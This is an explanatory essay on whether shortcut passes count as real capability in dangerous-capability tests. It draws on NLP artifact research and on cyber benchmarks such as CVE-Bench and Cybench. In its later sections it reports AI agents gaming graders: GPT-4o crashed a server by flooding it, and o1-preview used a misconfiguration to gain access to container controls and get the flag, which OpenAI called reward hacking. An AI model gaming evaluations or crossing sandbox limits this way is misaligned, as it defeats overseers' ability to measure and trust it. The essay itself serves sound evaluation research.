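# Do shortcut solutions count as real capability in tests for dangerous AI abilities?

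## What a shortcut is and what a hazard evaluation is for

In AI testing, a shortcut is a way of passing a test item that the test's designer did not intend. Around 2018 to 2020, researchers who build tests of language understanding learned to discount answers that models reached this way, because a model that picks the right option based on a telltale word has given little evidence that it understood the question. Companies and governments now also test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Discounting shortcuts suits these tests less well, because a model that gets into a server by an unplanned route has still broken in.

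### Benchmarks and GLUE

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give every model the same items, so they can rank models by a single number, often on a public leaderboard.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, was a prominent benchmark made up of nine English-language tasks drawn from existing datasets. In one task the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, in another whether a film review is favourable, and in another whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Research teams ran their models on the test items and uploaded the answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and an average over all nine. The benchmark was designed to favour models that could carry knowledge of language from one task to another.

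*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how well people do on the same items. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers without special expertise, gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 items from each test set. The workers averaged 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder replacement for GLUE, reports that the best model had reached 88.4 by early July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE appeared.

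Nangia and Bowman called that human figure a conservative estimate. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7, about ten points above BERT, then one of the leading language models. GLUE's designers also wrote a separate diagnostic set by hand to test things like negation and quantifiers. The best models scored 0.42 on it, compared with 0.80 for human experts and about 0 for guessing. So models had overtaken ordinary people on GLUE's main score but were still far behind experts on items built to leave few superficial cues.

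Four of the nine tasks are forms of natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" should be labeled "entailment".

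*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces this pair from the instructions for one of the large inference datasets. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for that dataset, and their habits left patterns that often let a simple program guess the label without seeing the premise.

### Shortcuts, artifacts and the conditions that matter

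Gururangan and colleagues called those traces annotation artifacts. More generally, an artifact is any accidental feature of a test that makes a shortcut possible, such as a telltale word in a sentence or a file of answers left on the test machine. The intended capability is the ability the designer wants a pass to show. In natural language inference, it is working out what follows from a sentence. If workers tend to write "not" or "nobody" when they need a contradiction, those words are the artifact, and the rule "answer contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a negation" is the shortcut.

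A shortcut doesn't require bad faith on the model's part. Late-2025 guidance from the US standards agency NIST on AI models that cheat on evaluations treats the evaluator's intent as what matters for a measurement's validity. A solution can violate that intent even if it broke no rule in the model's instructions and nothing available to the model indicated that the designer expected something else.

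In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when the conditions change. (A decision rule is whatever the model in effect uses to get from an input to an answer.) To demonstrate this, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that kept this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape.

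A network that had only memorised its training pictures would have failed on the first set of new ones. The position rule still worked on that set because the new pictures came from the same source and had the same accidental pattern. This is why the usual precaution of testing on held-back items does not catch shortcuts.

The second condition makes "shortcut" a relative term. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network could also have told the moons from the stars by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Such a network would still work if the shapes were moved, but it would fail if their sizes changed. Whether pixel-counting is a shortcut therefore depends on whether anyone wants to use the network on pictures in which the sizes vary.

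The same holds for one of their real examples, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Its predictions were reasonably good for the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poor for new ones. The token rule is so plainly a failure because people want to use the classifier in new hospitals.

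Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". People who test for dangerous abilities have to state which conditions matter, while language researchers mostly didn't have to, because they wanted models that could handle language anywhere.

### Hazard evaluations and threat models

A hazard evaluation, also called a dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether a model could help cause, or itself cause, serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early and influential case for such tests. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they listed nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception and help with acquiring weapons. They distinguished whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm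 from whether it has a propensity to do so. Their rule of thumb for capability is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions.

A high score on a hazard evaluation is bad news, unlike a high score on most benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, and one may judge it less safe for that reason, since GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

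The results inform decisions about whether to train a model further, whether to release it and how closely to guard it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out from their tests that the models would meaningfully help novices develop a biological weapon. It also warns that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

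To decide what to test, evaluators need a threat model, an account of who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, against which target and with which resources. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats threat modelling as the basis of the whole assessment and describes it as iterative work, usually done with experts in the relevant field. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to maintaining a threat model for each category of risk it tracks. Under the framework, a category qualifies for tracking only if someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.

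In one simple threat model for cyberattacks, a criminal with little technical training uses a public chatbot to break into the records system of a small hospital, which has not updated its software for a year, and encrypts the files for ransom. Each part of this scenario affects how the test should be designed. Evaluators need different tasks and a different level of difficulty if the attacker is an AI agent acting without anyone's instruction, or if the target is a bank with a full-time security team.

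Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they use practice targets. A common test is the capture-the-flag task, which comes from competitions among human hackers. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a computer system with one or more deliberate weaknesses, and the contestant has to break in and retrieve it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. The fastest human teams took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

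In one of their tasks, the target is a small website protected by a password and several one-time codes. The model receives a copy of the site's code, with a dummy flag in place of the real one. A careful reader will find two weaknesses. One file exposes the username and password, and another checks the one-time codes so loosely that it accepts an input of the wrong type. The intended solution is to log in with the exposed password, send the malformed input and collect the real flag from the live site.

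The scorer awards 1 if the model submits the right string, called the flag, or if the flag appears in the output of one of its commands, and 0 otherwise. How the model found the flag does not affect the score. Zhang and colleagues also wrote intermediate questions for each task, such as which file contains the weakness, but these do not count in the unguided version. They regard well-chosen tasks of this kind as effective proxies for real hacking, but note that each one typically tests a single skill and that a real attack may chain many weaknesses together.

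### Two claims that a score may support

A score primarily describes how a model performed on a test. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that a score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, and that the further the claim goes beyond the evidence, the more justification it needs. Their example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is fair to infer that the model can answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs far more support.

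Two kinds of claim matter for shortcuts. An ability claim has the form "the model has ability X". People used GLUE scores to make such claims, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) says the benchmark became "a general marker of progress" for the field. A harm claim has the form "the model could bring about harm Y". It concerns a result in the world and doesn't specify how the model would produce it, which could be through any of several abilities or through luck, such as coming across a badly configured machine.

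Geirhos and colleagues retell a laboratory anecdote about rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling subtle colours apart. This was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. The original result was still good evidence that rats could get through a maze with painted walls, even though it was no evidence that they see fine differences of colour.

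Hazard evaluations are awkward because developers often state the results as claims about ability and then use them to support claims about harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes both practices. Company frameworks most often use capability thresholds for biosafety, which the Forum considers a less direct measure of risk but easier to test. With the alternative, an outcome-based threshold, developers start from a scenario in which a malicious user achieves some unacceptable result and assess how far the model would enable it.

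Several inferences separate a test score from a harm claim in either case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) derives proxy tasks from a risk model, then defines the settings in which to run them, and finally connects the results to a safety argument. A mistake at any step can mean that the score no longer supports the harm claim, which is itself only about what could happen. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates capability from realised harm, which also depends on what the user wants, where the model runs and whether a filter blocks its output.

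A shortcut affects the two claims differently. The ability claim assumes that the model passed by using the intended capability, and a shortcut makes that assumption false. The harm claim requires only that the attacker in the threat model could reach the harmful result by some route, which may be an unintended one.

Suppose a model attempting the website task finds an administrator's connection to the server that the exercise's builder forgot to close, and uses it to read the flag without touching the login page. The run provides no evidence that the model can exploit a loose comparison in a program's code. But real administrators also forget to close connections, and the criminal in the threat model does not care how the files get encrypted. Does a model pass if it reaches the harmful result by a route nobody intended?

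## Why language researchers treated shortcut success as spurious

Language researchers had faced a similar question a few years earlier, and their argument for discounting such passes runs roughly as follows:

1. People read a score on the test as a measure of a general ability, such as working out what follows from a sentence.
2. The cue exists only because of how the test's makers collected their data.
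3. A rule that relies on the cue will therefore fail on text from elsewhere.
4. So a pass that relied on the cue does not show that the model has the ability.

People did read scores this way. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes one researcher's view that solving natural language inference perfectly "entails human level understanding of language". Experiments between 2018 and 2020 then gave evidence about where the cues come from and where they fail. The conclusion that a model's success was spurious also requires that the model used the cue, and researchers later disagreed about how far the early experiments had shown that.

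### Guessing the label from half of the item

Gururangan and colleagues looked for cues by hiding the premise. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They used SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources. Without the premise, a program should do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. FastText got 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets.

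To find the giveaway words, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

In the SNLI dataset, some words occurred with a particular label more often than the separate frequencies of the word and the label would predict. "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" were associated with entailment, "tall" and "sad" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction.

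Many of these words plausibly come from how the crowdworkers did the job. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and many of the photos show dogs, so a worker who needed a false statement could write about a cat. Sleeping contradicts almost any activity a caption might describe. The workers' instructions gave "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a sample neutral hypothesis, and such purpose clauses became a sign of the neutral label.

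Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets, using a neural classifier. It clearly beat the commonest label on six of them:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Crowdworkers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
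| SciTail | Science questions and answers, turned into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | A program generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | A program swapped words for paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The largest relative gains came on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written on request, which is consistent with the cues coming from the collection process. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend across construction methods, and the type of cue varied between datasets. In FN+, the cue seems to have been bad grammar, because the word-swapping program often produced ungrammatical sentences when it made a "not entailed" item.

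On SPR, the classifier could tell without seeing the context that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false. Poliak and colleagues thought this knowledge about the world differed in kind from statistical accidents.

Researchers now call this kind of check a partial-input baseline. They train a new model from scratch on only one part of each item, test it on that same part, and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. Evaluators can run a version of this check on multiple-choice biology tests by showing a model the answer options without the question.

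Replacing the crowdworkers with language models did not remove the cues. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. BERT-based classifiers given only these hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, in a training set of about 134,000 pairs.

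In one of their tests, a classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. This complicates the claim that cue-based rules fail elsewhere, since such a rule can evidently carry over to new data if they come from a similar process.

### Rules that fail on other sentences

Hypothesis-only classifiers show that a cue is present. To find out whether a rule breaks when the cue is no longer reliable, researchers needed items on which the rule gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote such a set and called it HANS. They suspected that models were following three rules about word overlap:

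- A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

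These rules do well on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training items that support the first rule and only 261 that contradict it. For HANS, they wrote 30 sentence templates, 15 that agree with the rules and 15 that don't, and generated 1,000 items from each template.

They then tested four models that had learned the task from MultiNLI, including BERT, which scored about 84% on MultiNLI. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer. When the rules gave the wrong answer, the models mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

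People also found the items harder than MultiNLI's, but they did not fail in the same way as the models. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample and did about equally well on both kinds of item, while three linguists averaged 97%.

HANS is a challenge set, a collection of items that researchers write to expose a particular suspected rule. The results are good evidence that cue-based rules fail elsewhere. They also suggest that the training data largely caused the failure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 items of the HANS type to the training set, about 8% of its size, the same models generally did very well.

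The repair was uneven, however. In one experiment, the added data left out one type of item, in which a passive sentence entails the hypothesis, and BERT then got every item of that type wrong. The data still contained many passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

Niven and Kao (2019) found an even starker case in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item in their test gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to choose which of two statements, called warrants, makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

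BERT's best run reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. BERT reached 71% when it was given only the two warrants. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items. Choosing that warrant was right in 61% of those items.

Niven and Kao were able to cancel these cues because the wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim. They added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, "all other search engines redirect to Google" becomes the right warrant when the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly. A model that uses only the warrants has to give the same answer to both copies, so it gets exactly one of them right. After this change, BERT's best run fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

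Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The mirrored items are much stronger evidence for this than the warrants-only score, because they test the full model, which should have stayed above chance if it had any real grasp of the arguments. But the mirrored items balanced only one type of cue. When BERT also trained on negated items, it again beat chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to patterns that span the claim and the warrant.

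### Contrast sets and adversarial filtering

Negating every claim works only for a test with an unusually convenient structure, but contrast sets apply a similar idea to tests in general. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that a dataset's builders make small edits to some of its test items that change the right answer. For example, a statement about two photographs might say that two dogs of similar colour are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three" makes the statement false but keeps most of its wording, along with any cues in that wording. The editors work without consulting a model, so that the items do not simply reflect one model's weaknesses.

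Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and in all ten, leading models scored lower on the edited items than on the originals. The gap ranged from about 5 to 26 points and was largest on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The researchers also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original item and every edited version right. Consistency on DROP was 39%. People lost at most 7 points on the edited items in the four datasets where they were tested. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

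Adversarial filtering is more automatic. Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced it in *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. They chose wrong endings that a committee of fairly simple models would struggle to tell from the right one. According to a follow-up, *HellaSwag* (2019), the procedure re-splits the data at random each round, so that the final dataset is hard however it is divided into training and test items. People then remove any wrong endings that seem realistic.

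A later version, AFLite, deletes items instead of choosing new answers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

1. Use a language model to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random many times, each time training a simple classifier on one part and having it predict the labels of the other part.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
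4. Delete the most predictable items and repeat, until few predictable items remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Filtering cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 pairs to 182,000 and reduced a strong model's accuracy from 92% to 62%. The lower score could just mean that the remaining items are harder or contain more errors, so Le Bras and colleagues also tested whether training on the filtered data helped elsewhere. On the HANS items where the unbroken-run rule misleads, a model got 46% right after training on the filtered data, 28% after training on all of SNLI, and 20% after training on a random sample the same size as the filtered data. This suggests that the deleted items had been teaching rules that fail on other sentences. On items that need world knowledge, however, the model did slightly better after training on the random sample than on the filtered data (56% to 54%).

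Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that deleting items can create new artifacts. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed items and becomes a cue for those labels. They also pointed out that models can learn something real from easy items, such as that a dog is an animal.

### Objections from within the field

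Some critics thought the new checks caught too little. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argued that a low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of cues, although a high score does show that it has them. They demonstrated this by adding code words to SNLI. For instance, when the premise contained code word A, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Neither sentence's code word identified the label on its own, so a model that saw only one sentence gained nothing from the code. A model that saw both could get every item right without understanding either sentence.

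Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real dataset, SNLI. A hypothesis-only model got 70.1%, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the items that had looked hard. In one of these, the noun "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in SNLI's photos smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard this as an artifact, but people also tend to smile at cameras outside SNLI, so the pattern may be partly a fact about the world.

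*SWAG* had the same weakness. Its filters were mostly simple models, and BERT, which was much stronger and saw the whole item, soon solved it. Feng and colleagues still recommend partial-input baselines as a sanity check. Their objection is compatible with discounting shortcuts, because it implies that there are more shortcuts than the checks reveal.

The more damaging objection is that models may not depend on cues they could use. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models scored 92% to 93% on SNLI's easy items and 69% to 73% on its hard ones. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the models relied heavily on these cues, but a model that had learned only the cues would have failed most of the hard items.

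Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models that could ignore the context actually did. They selected items that a model had solved from partial input or through simple word patterns, and rewrote the context by hand so that the right label changed. They left the sentence containing the suspected cue unchanged, so a model that relied on the cue would usually repeat the old label, which was now wrong. They wrote 600 items this way, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset.

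RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 75% to 90% right for most kinds of change, even though it was trained on data full of cues. It got only 42% right when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", meaning they can show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues extended this to ten datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) and found more mixed results. They replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random, which nearly always makes neutral the correct label, and counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so in only 47% to 82% of cases, so they often ignored the premise.

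On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that also has strong partial-input cues, models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. The test can make a model look better than it is, because a model that relies on word overlap would also detect that a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Still, the contrast between the two datasets shows that the presence of a cue is not enough to tell whether a model depends on it, so researchers who want to discount a particular model's score need to test that model.

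Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, question the assumption that cues exist only because of how people made the data. They criticise balancing, which means adding or removing items until no feature predicts the label. In their example of four short reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word is a cue. A model could still memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good" as positive. If researchers also balance the pairs, the model has nothing left from which to learn what the words mean.

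Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a workable middle ground exists in dataset balancing, and think that it might be undesirable anyway. Much of what people know about the world is correlations that usually hold, such as that people are happy when they receive a gift. A reader who lacks further context should fall back on these correlations, and a perfectly balanced dataset would teach a model to ignore them. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful cues and can help models generalise. But they would rather train models on more varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, and let them decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

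This objection is weak for a cue like "cat" in SNLI, which predicts contradiction only in a collection where many captions mention dogs. It is stronger for the SPR example, because a model could use the knowledge that experts are sentient on other texts.

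## The argument that a working exploit counts

Knowing that experts are sentient is useful outside the benchmark, and an unplanned way into a server may work on other servers too. An argument for counting such passes in hazard evaluations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The purpose of a hazard evaluation is to find out whether a model can bring about a harmful effect.
2. An attacker does not care which route leads to that effect.
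3. In this run, an unintended route led to it.
4. So the pass is evidence that the model is dangerous.

The argument fits cybersecurity best, because evaluators can set up a real server, let a model attack it and check what happened.

### The overwhelmed server

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, meaning models that can run commands and react to the results, on 40 real flaws in web applications, all rated "critical" in severity. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the system security researchers use to number publicly known software flaws. For each task, the researchers install the flawed software on an isolated server and ask the agent to achieve any one of eight effects, such as copying secret data, logging in as the administrator or making the website unresponsive. A program on the server checks whether one of these effects has occurred.

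The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, uses a private version of the benchmark with some tasks of its own. In one task, CAISI intended the agent to use a known flaw to send the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding. The scorer recorded a pass, but CAISI classes the run as grader gaming, which means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

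Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini also passed tasks without using the intended flaw, and several models avoided it on the same few tasks. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by crashing the server in at least 4.8% of CAISI's CVE-Bench runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says the prompt at the time did not tell agents that they had to use the intended flaw, so they were not disobeying an instruction.

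### Effects and the skills behind them

CVE-Bench's design supports the premise that a hazard evaluation is about effects. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it achieves any of the eight goals. In one successful attack, they had told the agent about a flaw in one page of a payroll program. After failed attempts elsewhere, the agent logged in as administrator through a different flaw, in the login form, which they judge easier to find and exploit. Over five attempts, the same agent did better across the benchmark when it was given no description of the flaw, because it sometimes found an easier one. Zhu and colleagues worry that their scoring could miss successful attacks, because an agent might do damage that is not among the eight goals.

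CAISI asks more narrowly whether an agent can turn a particular published flaw into a working attack. GPT-4o's flood is no evidence of that ability, which matters to hazard evaluators because an agent that has it can probably exploit other published flaws, including ones that expose a hospital's records or let an intruder encrypt them. Flooding servers can only cause outages, so the intended skill would have been a better guide to harms outside the test than the effect the scorer recorded.

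Still, an outage is a harm. OpenAI's (2024) system card for its o1 models (a report on a model's tests and safeguards, published with the model) includes attacks on the availability of computer systems in its definition of cybersecurity risk. Zhu and colleagues note that denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable, have cost their victims millions of dollars. If the harm claim is that a model could cause an outage, GPT-4o's pass is directly relevant to it.

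### What an attacker cares about

Attackers have no reason to prefer an elegant attack to a crude one, and some evaluators also let the model choose its method. Anthropic, for example, describes its capture-the-flag tasks as open-ended, with no prescribed method. But attackers do care whether an attack works against their intended target and whether they need a model's help to carry it out.

GPT-4o's route looks weak on both counts. Flooding servers is one of the oldest internet attacks, and people with little training have long been able to do it with ready-made tools. Large commercial websites therefore commonly limit how much any one visitor can send and spread their traffic over many machines, so a flood from a single computer would probably not disturb a bank. The service also often recovers soon after the flood stops. A criminal trying to encrypt a hospital's files for ransom would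 gain nothing from it, because he needs the server to keep responding.

Someone who wanted to take a small clinic's booking site offline for a morning might only need to flood it with traffic, although they could probably do that without GPT-4o. Whether a person could do it unaided matters less if the threat model is an AI agent acting without anyone's instruction. No human attacker's skill then sets the baseline, and even an old and easy attack should count among the agent's capabilities.

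An attacker doesn't care how an exploit works, as long as it would work against the target in the threat model. If the attacker is a person, evaluators also need to ask how much the model adds to what that person could do alone.

### Passes without the effect

The server in GPT-4o's run did go down, but in other CVE-Bench runs the scorer recorded a success although the agent had not carried out the attack. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes several such errors in the benchmark's original version. In some tasks, the agent had to make the website contact a forbidden server. The scorer checked only whether anyone had contacted that server, and agents passed by contacting it themselves. In others, the agent had to get data out of a database by a particular method, and the scorer looked for a trace of that method in the database's log. An agent could leave the trace without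 getting any data. In two tasks, the scorer treated a failed login as a success.

The argument for counting shortcuts does not apply to these passes, because the agents did not cause the harmful effect by any route. Correcting the check on the forbidden server affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. Correcting the database check affected nine tasks and lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

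After making these corrections, Zhu and colleagues still measured success by effects. For the database tasks, they now require the agent to produce the data. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which used a later version of the benchmark, describes tasks that still require a concrete result, such as access to files or an outage. An evaluator can therefore reject a pass in which nothing harmful happened and still accept unplanned routes.

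### Which capability the pass shows

GPT-4o plainly used some capability in this run. But exploiting a published flaw, taking websites offline, and taking a weakly defended test server offline are three different capabilities, and they differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on philosophers' work on human abilities to define what it means for a model to have a capability. On their account, a model can do X, roughly, if it would reliably succeed when it tried to do X. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt, under which, across a range of tasks, the model succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

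"Trying" here doesn't imply a mind or a will. Evaluators can test for it by changing the task. If a model is trying to do X, its output should change when they alter something that matters to X and stay the same when they alter something that doesn't. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would give the same answer for 24 + 34, so it was not adding. They view BERT's reliance on word overlap in natural language inference similarly.

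The same check helps with GPT-4o. If CAISI had given it a server with a different flaw, an agent trying to exploit that flaw would have had to send something different, but the flood could have stayed the same. The best explanation is that the flood was aimed at making the server unresponsive, whether or not the server had the flaw.

Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators discard the outputs that were not directed at X before measuring how reliably the model succeeds. GPT-4o's flood would thus count neither for nor against its ability to exploit the flaw. If evaluators recorded it as a failed attempt, they might conclude that the model lacks a skill it had not tried to use.

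The run succeeded as an attempt to make the server unresponsive, but one success does not establish even that capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every word at random. It has some tiny chance of producing any output, including a working attack, but nobody would say that it can hack. Evaluators would have to see GPT-4o take websites offline repeatedly, on servers with different software and some protection, before crediting it with the general ability to do so. Several models got round the flaw on the same few CVE-Bench tasks, which suggests that these servers were easy to bring down and supports only the narrowest of the three descriptions.

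A narrow ability can still be useful. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who has memorised which vases in a collection are genuine Ming and which are forgeries. He can't detect forgeries in general, but he could work for an auctioneer who handles only those vases. They call this a "deployment-specific" ability. Attackers are often better placed than Kevin, because they can choose their targets. If a trick works only on servers with a certain weakness, a criminal who has no particular victim in mind can search for servers that have it.

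Attackers can also try again. Harding and Sharadin note that how reliable a model must be depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities people may worry if it succeeds in any situation at all. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60. Real attempts are seldom independent, since an attack that fails against a server once will usually fail again, and failures may alert the defenders. But a method that usually fails could still do a lot of damage if it is used against many different targets.

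Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers, for example, might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model could not create it alone. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the two kinds of ability to other work, but many claims about harm, including the one about the criminal and the hospital, are about what people can do with a model.

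### The misconfigured container

An older case shows how hard it can be to tell luck from ability in a single run. OpenAI's o1 system card of September 2024 describes an early version of o1-preview attempting a capture-the-flag task. The target was software in a container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like a small separate computer. A bug kept the container from starting, so the model could not do the task as designed.

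The model searched the network and found that a misconfiguration gave it access to the controls for all the test's containers. It tried to repair the broken container and failed. Then it used the controls to start a new copy that revealed the flag.

OpenAI called this reward hacking, meaning that the model had found an easier way to reach its goal in a task that was underspecified or should have been impossible. It considered the behaviour benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, and said its own security had not depended on the barrier the model crossed. But it also saw key elements of power seeking, because the model gained more access when its goal proved impossible and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

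o1-preview needed several steps to exploit the mistakes in the test's setup, including a change of plan after the repair failed, so it is hard to put the whole sequence down to chance. Luck clearly played a part, since the route existed only because of those mistakes, and the run is no evidence that the model could have broken into the intended software. Real networks also contain badly configured systems, so hazard evaluators have reason to care whether a model can find and use one, though they could not tell from this run how often it would.

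Later evidence was mixed. OpenAI reported in its December 2024 system card for the full o1 model that it had not seen such reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks. But o1 was among the models CAISI found passing CVE-Bench tasks without exploiting the intended flaw.

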